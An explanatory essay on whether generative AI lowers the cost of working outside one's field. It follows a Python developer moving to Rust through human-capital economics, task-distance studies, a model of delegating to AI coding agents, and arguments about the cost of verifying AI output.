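# Does generative AI lower the cost of working in an unfamiliar field? The evidence on AI as a substitute for domain knowledge

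## What domain knowledge is, and three ways AI could make it cheaper

Domain knowledge is knowledge specific to one field, such as a programming language, an occupation or an industry. It takes time to acquire and loses much of its value when a worker changes fields, which is one reason people tend to stay where they trained. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text and computer code on request, can supply some of that knowledge. Whether this lowers the cost of working in an unfamiliar field depends partly on how high that cost was before, which labour economists had been measuring for decades.

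A developer who has written Python for ten years may be asked to write a program in Rust, a newer language that firms choose for its speed and its protection against memory errors. She already knows how to break a problem into parts and test a solution, but she does not know Rust. Python manages memory for her while a program runs. Rust instead has "ownership" rules about which part of a program holds a piece of data and which other parts may read or change it. A component of the compiler, the borrow checker, rejects code that it cannot show to obey these rules. *The Usability of Ownership* (Crichton, 2020) calls the borrow checker a "notorious learning barrier". One difficulty is that it rejects some sound code, so a beginner who gets an error has to work out whether her design is wrong or the checker is unable to verify a correct one.

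Without AI, a developer new to Rust may need months to become productive in it. Google's *Rust fact vs. fiction* (2023) draws on a 2022 survey of the company's own Rust developers. More than two-thirds felt confident contributing to a Rust project within two months, but only a third said they were as productive in Rust as in their other languages by then. Just over half had reached that point within four months. These are self-reports from professionals at one firm, and the sample included more Rust enthusiasts than Google wanted, so the figures may understate how long Rust takes to learn. Prior experience probably matters too. An engineer writing for Microsoft (2019) relayed an estimate from Facebook that experienced C and C++ programmers were comfortable in Rust after about four weeks and fluent after eight, but those programmers were already used to managing memory by hand, unlike a Python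 developer.

She would also make mistakes, some of them because of her experience. Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020), in *Here We Go Again*, read 450 questions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow that linked one programming language to another. In 276 of them, or 61 percent, the person asking had carried over a wrong assumption from a language they knew. People post when they are stuck, so this is not an estimate of how often programmers make such errors. The errors were common even between closely related languages. They appeared in 24 of the 30 questions about Java and Kotlin, which run on the same platform, compared with 14 of the 30 about Java and C#.

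Rust seems to be a hard case of this. In interviews reported in *The many journeys of learning Rust* (LeVasseur, 2026), newcomers described writing Rust as if it were their old language for months or even years. One researcher at a carmaker's laboratory thought that senior people struggled more than a colleague who had hardly programmed before. The compiler's error messages help, and most of Google's respondents liked them. But *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (2023) notes that a message may suggest a small local edit when a newcomer's error lies in the structure of the whole program.

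### General and domain-specific human capital

Economists call what the developer lacks human capital. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, used the phrase "investing in human capital" for activities that raise a person's future real income by building resources into the person, such as schooling, medical care or training on the job. The cost of training, in his account, includes the trainee's time and effort, the teaching that others provide, and the equipment and materials. He wrote it as

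C = (MP′ − MP) + k

where MP′ is what the worker could have produced during the training period, MP is what she does produce, and k is the money spent on the training itself. Suppose that the developer's Python work is worth $12,000 a month and that she averages half of that in her first four months of Rust. The lost output comes to $24,000, before anyone pays for a course.

Becker then divided training by where it is useful. General training raises a worker's output at many firms. For example, a machinist who trained in the army can work in a steel plant or an aircraft factory. Specific training raises output mainly at the firm that provides it. The type of training determines who pays for it. In a competitive market, workers pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learn. An employer who paid for it would then have to match the higher wages that rivals would offer the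 trained worker, and would recover nothing. In practice, almost all training mixes general and specific skills (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2005).

By this test Rust is a general skill, since many firms use it. Yet it would do the developer little good as an accountant, and only some good if she went back to Python. Becker classifies skills by whether they are useful at other firms, but the question here is whether they are useful in other fields. Robert Gibbons and Michael Waldman made a similar distinction in 2004 with task-specific human capital, which is skill that a worker builds up on a particular task, keeps when she changes employer and loses when she changes task. Domain-specific human capital is, similarly, knowledge and skill that raise a worker's output in one domain and are largely lost when she moves to another. She keeps her general ability, which is the capacity to specify,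 break down and check work.

### How firmly specific skills hold people in place

The best measurements from before generative AI concern occupations. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, combined two German sources. One was a survey, repeated four times between 1979 and the late 1990s, in which about 30,000 employees each time reported which of nineteen tasks they performed, from repairing machines to negotiating or teaching. The other was a sample of social security records that followed more than 100,000 workers' jobs and wages from 1975 to 2001. (They kept only men in West Germany and left out the self-employed.)

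They described each of 64 occupations by nineteen numbers, the share of its workers who perform each task. For two occupations with shares q and r, the distance between them is

1 − Σqᵢrᵢ / √(Σqᵢ² × Σrᵢ²)

which is 0 if the two use the same tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no task in common. Paper processing and printing lie 0.002 apart. A banker and an unskilled construction worker lie 0.939 apart, the largest distance in the data. The same idea serves for any outsider, that is, a worker who did not train in the domain of the task (an insider did). Knowledge distance is how far the outsider's own domain lies from the one she is trying to work in.

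Workers who changed occupation tended to move to similar ones. They would have had no skill-related reason to do so if specific skills did not matter or were lost completely in any change of occupation. The average move covered a distance of 0.409, compared with 0.466 if workers had moved at random in proportion to the size of each occupation. The gap at the median was wider, 0.381 against 0.507. Moves also became shorter as careers went on, most of all for university graduates. I would not call the difference in averages enormous, and taste could explain part of it, since someone who likes research will look for another job that involves it. Taste less easily explains why, for graduates, pay in the old occupation predicted pay in the new one fairly well when the two were similar and hardly at all when they were very different.

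The estimates imply that a graduate who loses his job after ten years in an occupation takes a 12.3 percent wage cut if he moves to a similar occupation, at the near end of the moves people made, and a 30.1 percent cut if he moves to one at the far end. About 10 points of either cut come from losing skill that is useless in any other occupation, which adds about 1 percent to the wage each year. The rest comes from losing task-specific skill, which adds about 2.3 percent a year. He loses more of that skill the further he moves, which takes roughly 2 points off his wage for the near move and 20 for the far one. The draft of *How general is human capital?* attributes at least 40 percent of graduates' wage growth over their first ten years to task-specific skill. The published version (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) attributes up to 52 percent of overall wage growth to it.

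The two economists themselves stressed another implication of this result, that skills are more portable than people had thought. Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, found a similar pattern in the United States, where displaced workers' wage losses were more closely tied to a change in their mix of skills than to a change of industry or occupation in itself. Lost skill explains only part of these losses. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) cite research that found displaced workers still earning 10 to 15 percent less than expected fifteen years later, and they list the loss of a well-paying employer among the explanations, along with mismatched skills.

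These studies also look at changes of occupation, so they would miss a move from Python to Rust. And a fall in wages measures how much value a worker's old skills have lost, not how hard it is to acquire new ones. Still, the studies give a sense of how much skill substitution could matter, where AI supplies domain knowledge that the worker would otherwise need to acquire. If it worked well across occupations, the gap between the 12 percent and 30 percent figures should shrink.

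### Three claims about AI

People who say that AI makes expertise cheaper may mean any of three things:

- AI lowers the cost of producing work in a new domain.
- AI lowers the cost of learning the domain.
- AI lowers what the market pays for knowing it.

Suppose the Python developer describes the program she wants, an AI tool writes it in Rust, and her employer accepts it after some testing. The program has become cheaper to produce. But she may have learned almost nothing about ownership, which would leave her no better able to fix the next problem if the tool is unavailable. We also can't infer from her success what will happen to the pay of Rust specialists. It could even rise if cheaper programs lead firms to commission many more of them and someone has to review the difficult parts.

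Learning can also be the only thing that gets easier. Suppose the tool explains the borrow checker so well that she needs three weeks to learn instead of two months, but the Rust it writes is too poor to use, or her employer forbids AI-written code. The tool won't help her with a program due on Friday, but it will help with one due next quarter, because by then she will be able to write it herself.

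The market price of domain knowledge can fall even if AI doesn't help outsiders. If AI lets one experienced Rust developer do the work of three, and demand for Rust programs does not keep up, firms will pay less for Rust knowledge, while the Python developer will find Rust as hard as before. In Becker's terms, she invests in learning when the later gain in wages covers the cost, so a lower price for Rust knowledge could put her off even if learning had become easy. Programming in general has paid well. On the freelance platform studied in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), programming-intensive jobs averaged $344.75 and other jobs $239.05, although the price per job partly reflects the size of the job.

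One of LeVasseur's interviews shows how easily the claims can be confused. The founder of a consulting company said that with AI support "the difficulty of the language doesn't matter", and described hiring 20 to 25 high-school graduates in a developing country and training them as Rust programmers. These recruits may have learned Rust quickly, or they may be delivering Rust that they could not have written themselves. LeVasseur treats the question as open, since the answer depends partly on what code they can maintain independently. In either case, veterans' pay may fall if clients come to accept these recruits in their place.

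*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) uses two terms to separate producing from learning. A worker's production frontier is the set of domains in which she can deliver acceptable work by any means, including AI. Her skill frontier is the set in which she can do so unaided. The paper applies the distinction to programming languages. In its example, a Python developer who ships a Rust project by directing an AI tool has extended her production frontier, but the paper does not claim that she can now write Rust. A record of finished work can therefore reveal only the production frontier, and measuring the skill frontier requires testing her without AI.

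Even on the production side, she still has to judge whether the output is right, and the time and knowledge this takes are the verification cost. Rust's compiler does part of the checking by catching many memory errors automatically, but it can't check whether the program does what her employer wanted.

### Chat assistants and agents

How much of the Rust she must handle herself depends on the kind of tool. A chat assistant, which here includes tools that complete lines of code in an editor, suggests text or code that the user has to read, adapt and put in place. An agent carries out steps itself, such as editing files and running tests, under a person's direction. Quispe and Xu distinguish the two by who executes the work, not by the quality of the underlying model.

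With a chat assistant, the developer copies the suggested Rust into her project and runs the compiler. If the borrow checker rejects the code, she pastes the error into the chat and tries the next suggestion. Each time, she has to judge where the new code belongs. An agent can do this without her, using the compiler's errors to revise the code until the program builds, but she may not be able to read the finished program. In Quispe and Xu's formal model of this difference, a chat assistant helps in proportion to what the developer already knows of the language, while an agent can also help where she knows next to nothing.

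The two kinds of tool arrived a few years apart. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, previewed its completion tool Copilot in June 2021 and made it generally available by June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Hobbyists and researchers soon wrapped chat models in programs that could open files, but the models performed poorly. In late 2023 the best one resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real problems that users had reported in software projects.

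Agents came to public attention in March 2024, when Cognition introduced Devin, and reached a mass market over the following year or so. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf added agent modes in November 2024, and Copilot added one in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview that month and in full on May 22, 2025. OpenAI's Codex agent also appeared in May. By then the best model resolved more than 70 percent of a human-checked set of SWE-bench-style tasks. This is not quite the same test as the earlier one, but the difference could hardly account for so large a jump.

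These dates limit what any study can show. A 2023 experiment in which outsiders failed with a chat assistant is weak evidence about what they could do with an agent two years later. Similarly, if a Python developer ships Rust with an agent in 2025, that doesn't show she could have done it with ChatGPT in 2023. Records from 2025 onward are also harder to interpret because many workers by then had both kinds of tool open at once.

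## The case that AI can stand in for domain knowledge

*AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, by the labour economist David Autor, makes the best-known argument that AI could open expert work to more people. It was published in February 2024, when chat assistants were common but usable agents were not. Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competency a particular task requires, and says it earns a premium only if it is both necessary and scarce. For example, air traffic controllers and crossing guards both keep people from colliding, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could do a crossing guard's job immediately, while a guard would need years of training to work as a controller.

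Autor bases his hopes for AI on his reading of how earlier computers affected workers. Programmers could automate only work whose rules they could write down, such as bookkeeping, and this displaced many clerks and production workers. Doctors, lawyers and engineers gained because easier access to information improved their decisions, which few other people could make. AI systems learn from examples, so they can pick up some of the judgement that nobody managed to write down as rules. Autor thinks guidance from AI could let workers without elite training make some of the decisions that doctors, lawyers and software engineers now make.

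Autor's main example is nurse practitioners, registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, which only physicians used to do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. The example doesn't involve AI, though electronic patient records helped the nurses make better decisions. Autor gives most of the credit to new training programmes, certification, and changes in the law that the physicians' lobby strongly opposed. The example shows that expert work can move to people with less training, but it is weaker evidence that software can replace the training, since these nurses went back to school for it.

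Autor argues that AI could help people who already have relevant training, but he does not claim that it can stand in for domain knowledge. He imagines using a YouTube video to replace the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house, having never held a pair of electrical pliers. His fuse box differs from the one in the video, and he risks a shock or a fire. An electrician could have used the same video safely. Similarly, Autor expects that AI could guide an experienced medical worker in using an unfamiliar type of catheter, but that an untrained adult would be in trouble as soon as the procedure departed from the instructions. He calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

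So Autor's argument covers outsiders who start fairly close to the new field. It applies much better to a Python developer who needs to write Rust than to an accountant who does. The experiments he cites are even more limited. In one, AI suggestions brought new customer-service agents to the level of experienced ones in three months instead of ten, but these agents were novices in their own job.

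### Which tasks the machine takes over

Whether automation lets more people into an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, model this by assuming that a worker can do every task at or below her own level of expertise and none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain in it. In their model, automating the hardest tasks lets less expert workers enter, which pushes wages down. Automating the easy tasks makes the job more specialised, so fewer people qualify and wages rise.

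Computers had both effects on American clerks. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 after inflation. Accounting clerks and bookkeepers lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

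Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measure expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in a task's description is, reasoning that uncommon words tied to one field usually mark knowledge that few people have. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), which applies the framework to AI, reports that wages rise by 18 percent when an occupation's required expertise rises by one standard deviation. Employment tends to move in the opposite direction. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that each clerk became more productive and employers may have needed fewer of them.

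If AI took over the part of Rust programming that requires knowing Rust and left the specifying and testing to people, Rust programmers should become more numerous and earn less, as inventory clerks did. But the ladder fits this case poorly, because a Python developer's expertise is different from a Rust developer's, not lower, and some of it is just as hard. The model also assumes that once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. That was roughly true of calculating prices, but it is less clearly true of AI-written code, which someone still has to check.

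### A developer's three options

Quispe and Xu directly model the move into an unfamiliar field and include the cost of checking. In their model, a developer decides each month whether to take on a project in a given language. She can work alone, use a chat assistant or delegate to an agent. She picks the option with the largest surplus and takes the project if that surplus is at least zero. I leave out risk at first and use made-up numbers throughout.

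If she works alone, her surplus is

V(alone) = ω + sμ − b

Here ω is the value of the opportunity, which varies by project. Her skill in the language, s, runs from 0 to 1, and her match productivity, μ, is how productive she expects to be in that language per unit of skill. The product sμ is the output she expects from her own work. The activation cost, b, is what it takes to start working in the language at all.

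Setting the surplus to zero gives the entry threshold, the least valuable project she would accept:

T(alone) = b − sμ

Suppose the activation cost of Rust is 10, her skill is 0.1 and her match productivity is 10. Her threshold is then 10 − (0.1 × 10) = 9. In Python, with a skill of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, it would be 1. She therefore accepts nearly any Python project but only the best Rust ones.

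A chat assistant changes her surplus to

V(chat) = V(alone) + γs − r

where γ is how much the assistant would add for a fully skilled user and r is the cost of dealing with it, such as writing prompts and reading the answers. The benefit is proportional to s because she still has to work each suggestion into the program herself. Suppose γ is 5 and r is 1. In Python the assistant gains her 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. In Rust it gains her 0.5 and costs her 1, so she is better off without it, and her threshold stays at 9.

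This result depends on an assumption about r. Because the benefit is proportional to skill, even a little skill brings a small benefit. If the assistant cost her only 0.2 to use, her Rust threshold would drop to 8.7. Quispe and Xu rule this out by assuming that the benefit never exceeds the cost of use in an unfamiliar language, which they call needing a foothold.

I think the assumption is the most questionable part of the model. A beginner who can't read a borrow-checker error can still ask a chat assistant to explain it, and she may gain more from the explanation than an expert would. Quispe and Xu note that early experiments with chat assistants found the largest gains among the least skilled workers. They suggest that entry into new languages depends on a developer's general ability and how many languages she has yet to try, rather than on her skill level. That may be right about agents,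 but it doesn't show that chat assistants are useless to beginners.

### How an agent lowers the threshold

With an agent, the surplus becomes

V(agent) = ω + (1 − λ)sμ + λaz − κ − c − b

The new symbols, with values for the example, are:

- λ, the share of the work she delegates (0.8)
- a, her general ability (1)
- z, the agent's competence, which rises as the technology improves (8)
- κ, her verification cost (2)
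- c, the cost of the computing the agent uses (0.5)

She still does a fifth of the work herself, at her own low productivity. The agent does the rest, and the value of its output depends on its competence and her general ability. Her skill in Rust affects only the fifth she does herself and the verification cost, which Quispe and Xu assume is the same or lower for someone who knows the language better.

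The new threshold is

T(agent) = b − (1 − λ)sμ − λaz + κ + c

which comes to 10 − 0.2 − 6.4 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.9. Projects worth between 5.9 and 9 now get done, although she would have refused them before. Quispe and Xu call this range the activation band. Projects worth more than 9 would have gone ahead anyway, and projects worth less than 5.9 still don't. If Rust projects were equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10, she would accept 10 percent of them without the agent and 41 percent with it.

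The drop in the threshold is

T(alone) − T(agent) = λ(az − sμ) − κ − c

or 0.8 × (8 − 1) − 2.5 = 3.1. The first term is what she gains by replacing her own weak Rust with the agent's better Rust, and the rest is what delegation costs her. It follows that a poor agent is no help. In this example its competence has to exceed about 4.1 before the threshold moves at all. Quispe and Xu think this is why the agents of 2023 did so little to bring new languages within reach.

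A capable agent doesn't help everyone either. If her general ability were 0.5, the gain would be 0.8 × (4 − 1) = 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 needed to justify delegation, even if she could check the work as easily as before. If she had no general ability, the agent's output would be worth nothing to her. In the model, AI can replace knowledge of Rust but not the ability to specify what a program should do and judge whether it does it.

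She would not delegate Python either, because her own output of 9 exceeds the agent's 8. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, reach a similar conclusion by treating AI as a coworker that needs supervision. Supervising takes time from the worker's own work, so AI can help only if it produces more in an hour of supervision than she would have produced in that hour on the same tasks. Suppose a Rust module takes three hours to supervise. A Python developer who would need ten hours to write it gains from using AI, but a Rust specialist who would need two does not.

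But Koren and colleagues assume that the tool's output per hour of supervision depends only on the tool. This overstates what an outsider can do with it, because it implies that she supervises as efficiently as a specialist. They also hold the worker's job fixed, so their model can explain why she would use AI for an occasional Rust task but not whether she would move into Rust work.

Risk can make the agent less attractive. In the full version of Quispe and Xu's model, the developer is unsure how well she suits the language, and the agent may make errors that she misses. The model reduces the value of each option by ρ/2 times the variance of its payoff, where ρ measures how much she dislikes risk. Delegating reduces the risk from her own work, because she does less of it, but adds risk from the agent's work.

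Suppose ρ is 1, the standard deviation of her match productivity is 5, and the agent's errors have a variance of 2. Her threshold for working alone rises only from 9 to about 9.1, because she has so little skill to be unsure about. Her threshold with the agent rises from 5.9 to about 6.9. The band between the two thresholds shrinks from 3.1 to 2.2, so in this example an outsider's caution makes delegating less attractive.

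### What the model predicts

The first prediction is that people with agents will use more languages for the first time. Suppose that a specialist knows two of twenty languages and would never use the other eighteen on her own. With an agent, she has a 10 percent chance each month of starting to use each language she hasn't yet tried. She should start 1.8 new languages in the first month and 1.6 in the second, and the number should keep falling as fewer remain to try. After six months she will have used about 8.4 of the eighteen. First uses should therefore jump and then decline, and the decline doesn't mean that people have gone back to their old habits. The total number of languages they have ever used should keep growing.

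Specialists should also start using the most new languages. A generalist who already knows twelve of the twenty languages has only eight left, so at the same 10 percent rate she starts 0.8 in the first month, less than half as many as the specialist. Among specialists, those with more general ability should start the most, because they use the agent more effectively and check its work with less effort.

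Quispe and Xu call this their sharpest prediction about who benefits, and they report that GitHub records support the part about specialists. But much of the prediction is arithmetic, because specialists have more languages left to try. It also assumes that a given developer finds every unfamiliar language equally easy to enter, whatever the knowledge distance. Anything else that gave developers a fixed chance of trying each new language, such as a wave of new projects, would also produce more first uses among specialists, though a general increase in activity would not if people just did more of what they already did.

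The model also implies that knowing a particular language is less valuable with the agent. Suppose the developer studies Rust until her skill rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Without the agent, her threshold falls by 1, from 9 to 8. With it, the threshold falls by only 0.2, from 5.9 to 5.7, plus whatever the extra knowledge saves her in checking. If she instead improves her general ability from 1 to 1.1, her threshold with the agent falls by at least 0.64, while her threshold without it doesn't change.

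In Becker's terms, the Python developer has less reason to invest in learning Rust and more reason to invest in learning to specify and check work. Quispe and Xu's conclusion draws the same implication for the labour market, but only if agents do let people work outside their own fields. Their model has no wages or employers. It also takes the value of each project as given, although thousands of other Python developers could get the same agent and bid for the same Rust projects.

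Most importantly, the agent in the model moves only the production frontier and does not improve the developer's unaided skill. Her s is 0.1 both before and after she uses the agent, so her threshold would return to 9 if the agent became unavailable. In an appendix, she does learn from working with the agent, but only about how well the language suits her, and her estimate of that may fall as well as rise. Quispe and Xu treat this learning as secondary and use it to explain why someone might stay with a language after first delegating work in it to the agent.

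The size of the band also depends heavily on the verification cost, which the example simply sets at 2 for someone who barely knows the language she is checking.

### When workers become interchangeable

If AI did supply most of the domain knowledge in a job, employers might care less about whom they hired. In *The Commoditization of Labor*, Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) give a theory of how this could affect pay. They study standardising technology in general, with examples from fast food and warehouses, and don't model AI specifically. When Steinsson worked at McDonald's in the 1990s, they write, salting the hamburger was the only part of making a meal that took any real judgement.

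In their model a worker is present for every task, but the firm's technology determines how well some of the tasks turn out. If q is the quality of that technology, k the worker's know-how and h the share of tasks the firm has standardised, the output of a job is

q^h × k^(1−h)

With no standardisation, a worker with twice the know-how of another produces twice as much. When the firm has standardised half the tasks, she produces 41 percent more than the other, and when it has standardised nine-tenths, only 7 percent more. The firm then lowers its hiring bar and fills vacancies faster, and workers have less power to bargain for higher pay because they are easier to replace.

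Fukui and colleagues prove that in firms with good technology and a high degree of standardisation, further standardisation raises output per worker and lowers the average wage. When they fit their model to American data, firms with at least 10,000 employees raise their degree of standardisation, h, from 0.5 to about 0.63. Their output per worker rises by more than 25 percent and their wages fall by about 8 percent.

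Wages fall here because employers gain bargaining power, whereas in the process Autor and Thompson describe, they fall because more people qualify for the occupation. This happens only if a job survives when its holder leaves, as a place behind a shop counter does, and new jobs are costly to create. Competition can undo part of the effect. If all firms were alike and standardised equally, workers' share of output would stay the same, because a McDonald's worker could threaten to leave for Burger King as easily as McDonald's could threaten to replace her.

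*Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"* (Kim, 2026) notes that replacing workers may remain costly in practice, and that direct evidence on whether large firms have become more standardised would strengthen the case. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) applies the theory to generative AI and reports supporting evidence from the freelance platform Upwork.

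A firm that no longer cares much about Rust knowledge would be more likely to hire an outsider like the Python developer, but it would pay her less than it used to pay a Rust developer. Autor worries about the extreme case, in which everyone is an expert and so nobody can earn a living from expertise.

Things might not go that far, because in Quispe and Xu's model the value of an agent's output depends on the general ability of the person directing it. In their example, a developer with an ability of 1 gets output worth 6.4 from the agent, and one with an ability of 0.5 gets 3.2. An employer might stop asking whether applicants know Rust and still have good reason to prefer the first developer.

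## The case that AI is only as useful as the knowledge its user brings

In the delegation model, the agent brings new Rust projects within reach because the example sets the cost of checking its work at only 2. Suppose that checking costs the Python developer 6 and nothing else changes. Her threshold with the agent becomes

T(agent) = 10 − 0.2 − 6.4 + 6 + 0.5 = 9.9

She would accept a project worth 9 without the agent, so delegating gains her nothing and she still stays out of most Rust work. The agent stops being worthwhile once checking costs more than 5.1.

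Repeated checking could easily bring the cost to 6. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described reviewing all of an agent's code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. Three rounds of checking at 2 each would come to 6.

The dispute is therefore over how fast the effort of verification rises with knowledge distance. Quispe and Xu assume only that an unfamiliar language is no easier to check than a familiar one, so the effort could rise slowly or steeply. Suppose distance runs from 0 for the developer's own language to 1 for a field that has nothing in common with it, and checking takes 1 unit of effort at distance 0. If the effort rises by 5 units over the full range, with the rest of the example fixed, the agent is worth using up to a distance of 0.82. If it rises by 20, the limit is about 0.2, which might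 cover a closely related language and little else.

### Judging the output

One reason to expect a steep rise is that an outsider may not recognise bad work. Suppose the agent's Rust program compiles and runs correctly when the Python developer tries it. A Rust specialist might notice a call to "unwrap", which stops the program if an expected value is missing, and ask whether that could happen in use. The Python developer might not know to ask, and reading the code for longer wouldn't necessarily help her.

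*What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a rapid review of the skills researchers need, found that domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs were the competencies mentioned most often in the literature. For example, a researcher who has AI summarise studies still needs to notice when it misrepresents a finding. But the review counted what the literature recommends and did not test whether people without domain expertise do worse.

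Even after catching an error, a user may need domain knowledge to correct it. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who finds an error redoes the task herself. Suppose the AI fails one time in five and the worker catches half of the failures. A specialist who needs 10 hours to do the task alone would then spend an average of one hour on corrections, and an outsider who needs 40 hours would spend four. The outsider could save some of that time by checking less carefully, but she would leave more errors in the work her employer receives. In practice, an AI agent can often fix an error once someone points it out, which would narrow the difference in correction time.

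Reports of large gains among inexperienced users are hard to interpret because someone who misses errors will think the work is finished sooner. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing an agent's output. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) call developers who approve work they can no longer judge "hollow orchestrators". They offer the term as a warning, based on a survey of Microsoft developers, and did not measure how many developers fit it.

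Specialists also have trouble checking AI's work. *DeepFact* (2026) planted errors in AI-written research reports, asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check the claims, and concluded that expert verification was unreliable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, and 140 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. If specialists no longer read most of the code, their advantage over the Python developer may be smaller than people who make this argument assume.

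### Knowing what to ask for

An outsider may also leave out something an insider would know to mention. The Python developer might ask for a program to process sensor readings without saying which parts will need the same data at the same time. In Python she could often settle that later, but in Rust it affects the design from the start.

Some evidence of this problem comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study in which people used large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to assess medical cases. The models did well alone, but people using them were no better than a control group at judging urgency and worse at identifying relevant conditions. They gave the models incomplete information and chose poorly among the several possible answers a model typically suggested.

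People with related training seem to do better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. This fits the idea that related knowledge makes AI more useful, but the two studies used different tasks. A student can also score well by copying a correct answer without being able to judge it.

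Missing information is probably the easiest of the outsider's problems to fix, since an assistant can ask for it. It is harder for the assistant to help her choose between two plausible answers if she has no reason of her own to prefer either.

### Absorptive capacity

A much older argument implies that outsiders will struggle to use new knowledge even when it is freely available. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially depends largely on the related knowledge the firm already has. They call this ability absorptive capacity.

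They start with how individuals learn. People remember new information by linking it to concepts they already hold, so they learn new material most easily when it is close to what they know. Anderson, Farrell and Sauers (1984) found that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who were new to programming. Pirolli and Anderson (1985) found that almost all students wrote new programs by analogy with example programs, and that their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

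AI can give an outsider as many examples as she wants and explain them, but Cohen and Levinthal stress that brief exposure is not enough. They cite Harlow's finding that when practice on one type of problem stops too early, little of it carries over to the next. A developer who approves finished Rust programs sees many examples but gets little practice.

Cohen and Levinthal also discuss "gatekeepers", members of a firm who follow outside research and translate it for their colleagues. An AI tool could do something similar for an outsider. But in their account, the colleagues need some background of their own to make use of a gatekeeper, and may need a lot if their knowledge is very different from the gatekeeper's.

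The argument applies more clearly to the skill frontier than to the production frontier. In 1990, somebody in a firm usually had to understand a new technique before the firm could use it, whereas an agent can deliver a working program that its user does not understand. The Pascal example is much more encouraging for the Python developer than for an accountant, because the developer is also moving between languages, even if some of what she carries over will be wrong.

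Cohen and Levinthal add that a diverse background makes learning easier because new information is more likely to connect with something familiar. This complicates Quispe and Xu's prediction that specialists will start using the most new languages. In the earlier example, if the generalist's broader knowledge raised her monthly chance of starting each untried language from 10 to 25 percent, she would start 2 languages on average in the first month, while the specialist would start 1.8.

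### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the verification argument to the whole economy. As AI makes work cheap to produce, they argue, growth comes to depend on how much of that work people can afford to check. They write the cost of checking a task as

c = w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes for reality to show whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment may take years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result without waiting for it.

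If AI can do a task cheaply but checking the output costs more than a firm will spend, the firm may use it unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this the runaway risk zone. They expect firms to pay for expert checking mainly where mistakes would be expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare or finance. Even there, they expect firms to check samples and run automated tests instead of reviewing everything.

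At the same wage, a check by an outsider with a fifth of a specialist's experience would cost five times as much as one by the specialist. But specialists usually earn more. If a specialist has four times a novice's experience and earns eight times the wage, each of the specialist's checks costs twice as much, and the formula would favour the novice. That result is misleading because the formula treats a novice as a slower expert, when an outsider may never find the error.

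Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge the work of a hundred, so checking can be scarce even among experts. They also expect easier experimentation to help people move between fields faster and discover what they are good at, which supports the opposing case. But in their model, people build experience by doing the work or practising it deliberately, so an outsider who only delegates would not get much better at checking. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how far checking limits firms' output.

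### One weak step

The O-ring argument explains why a single gap in someone's knowledge could matter so much. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, production consists of several tasks, and the expected value of the product is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the task. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker has a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or that she always reduces its value by 5 percent. More workers can't make up for low quality, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

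Suppose a Rust project has five steps, each scored for quality from 0 to 1, and the scores multiply to give the share of the project's possible value that is achieved. A specialist who scores 0.95 on every step achieves 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If the Python developer matches her on four steps but scores only 0.5 on the fifth, the value falls to 0.41.

If AI raises the weak step from 0.5 to 0.8, the value recovers to 0.65, which weakens the case for leaving the project to the specialist. Because the steps are multiplied together, a single gap does a lot of damage and filling it adds a lot of value, especially for someone who is good at everything else. If the developer's other four steps were at 0.7, the same improvement would add only 0.07 instead of 0.24.

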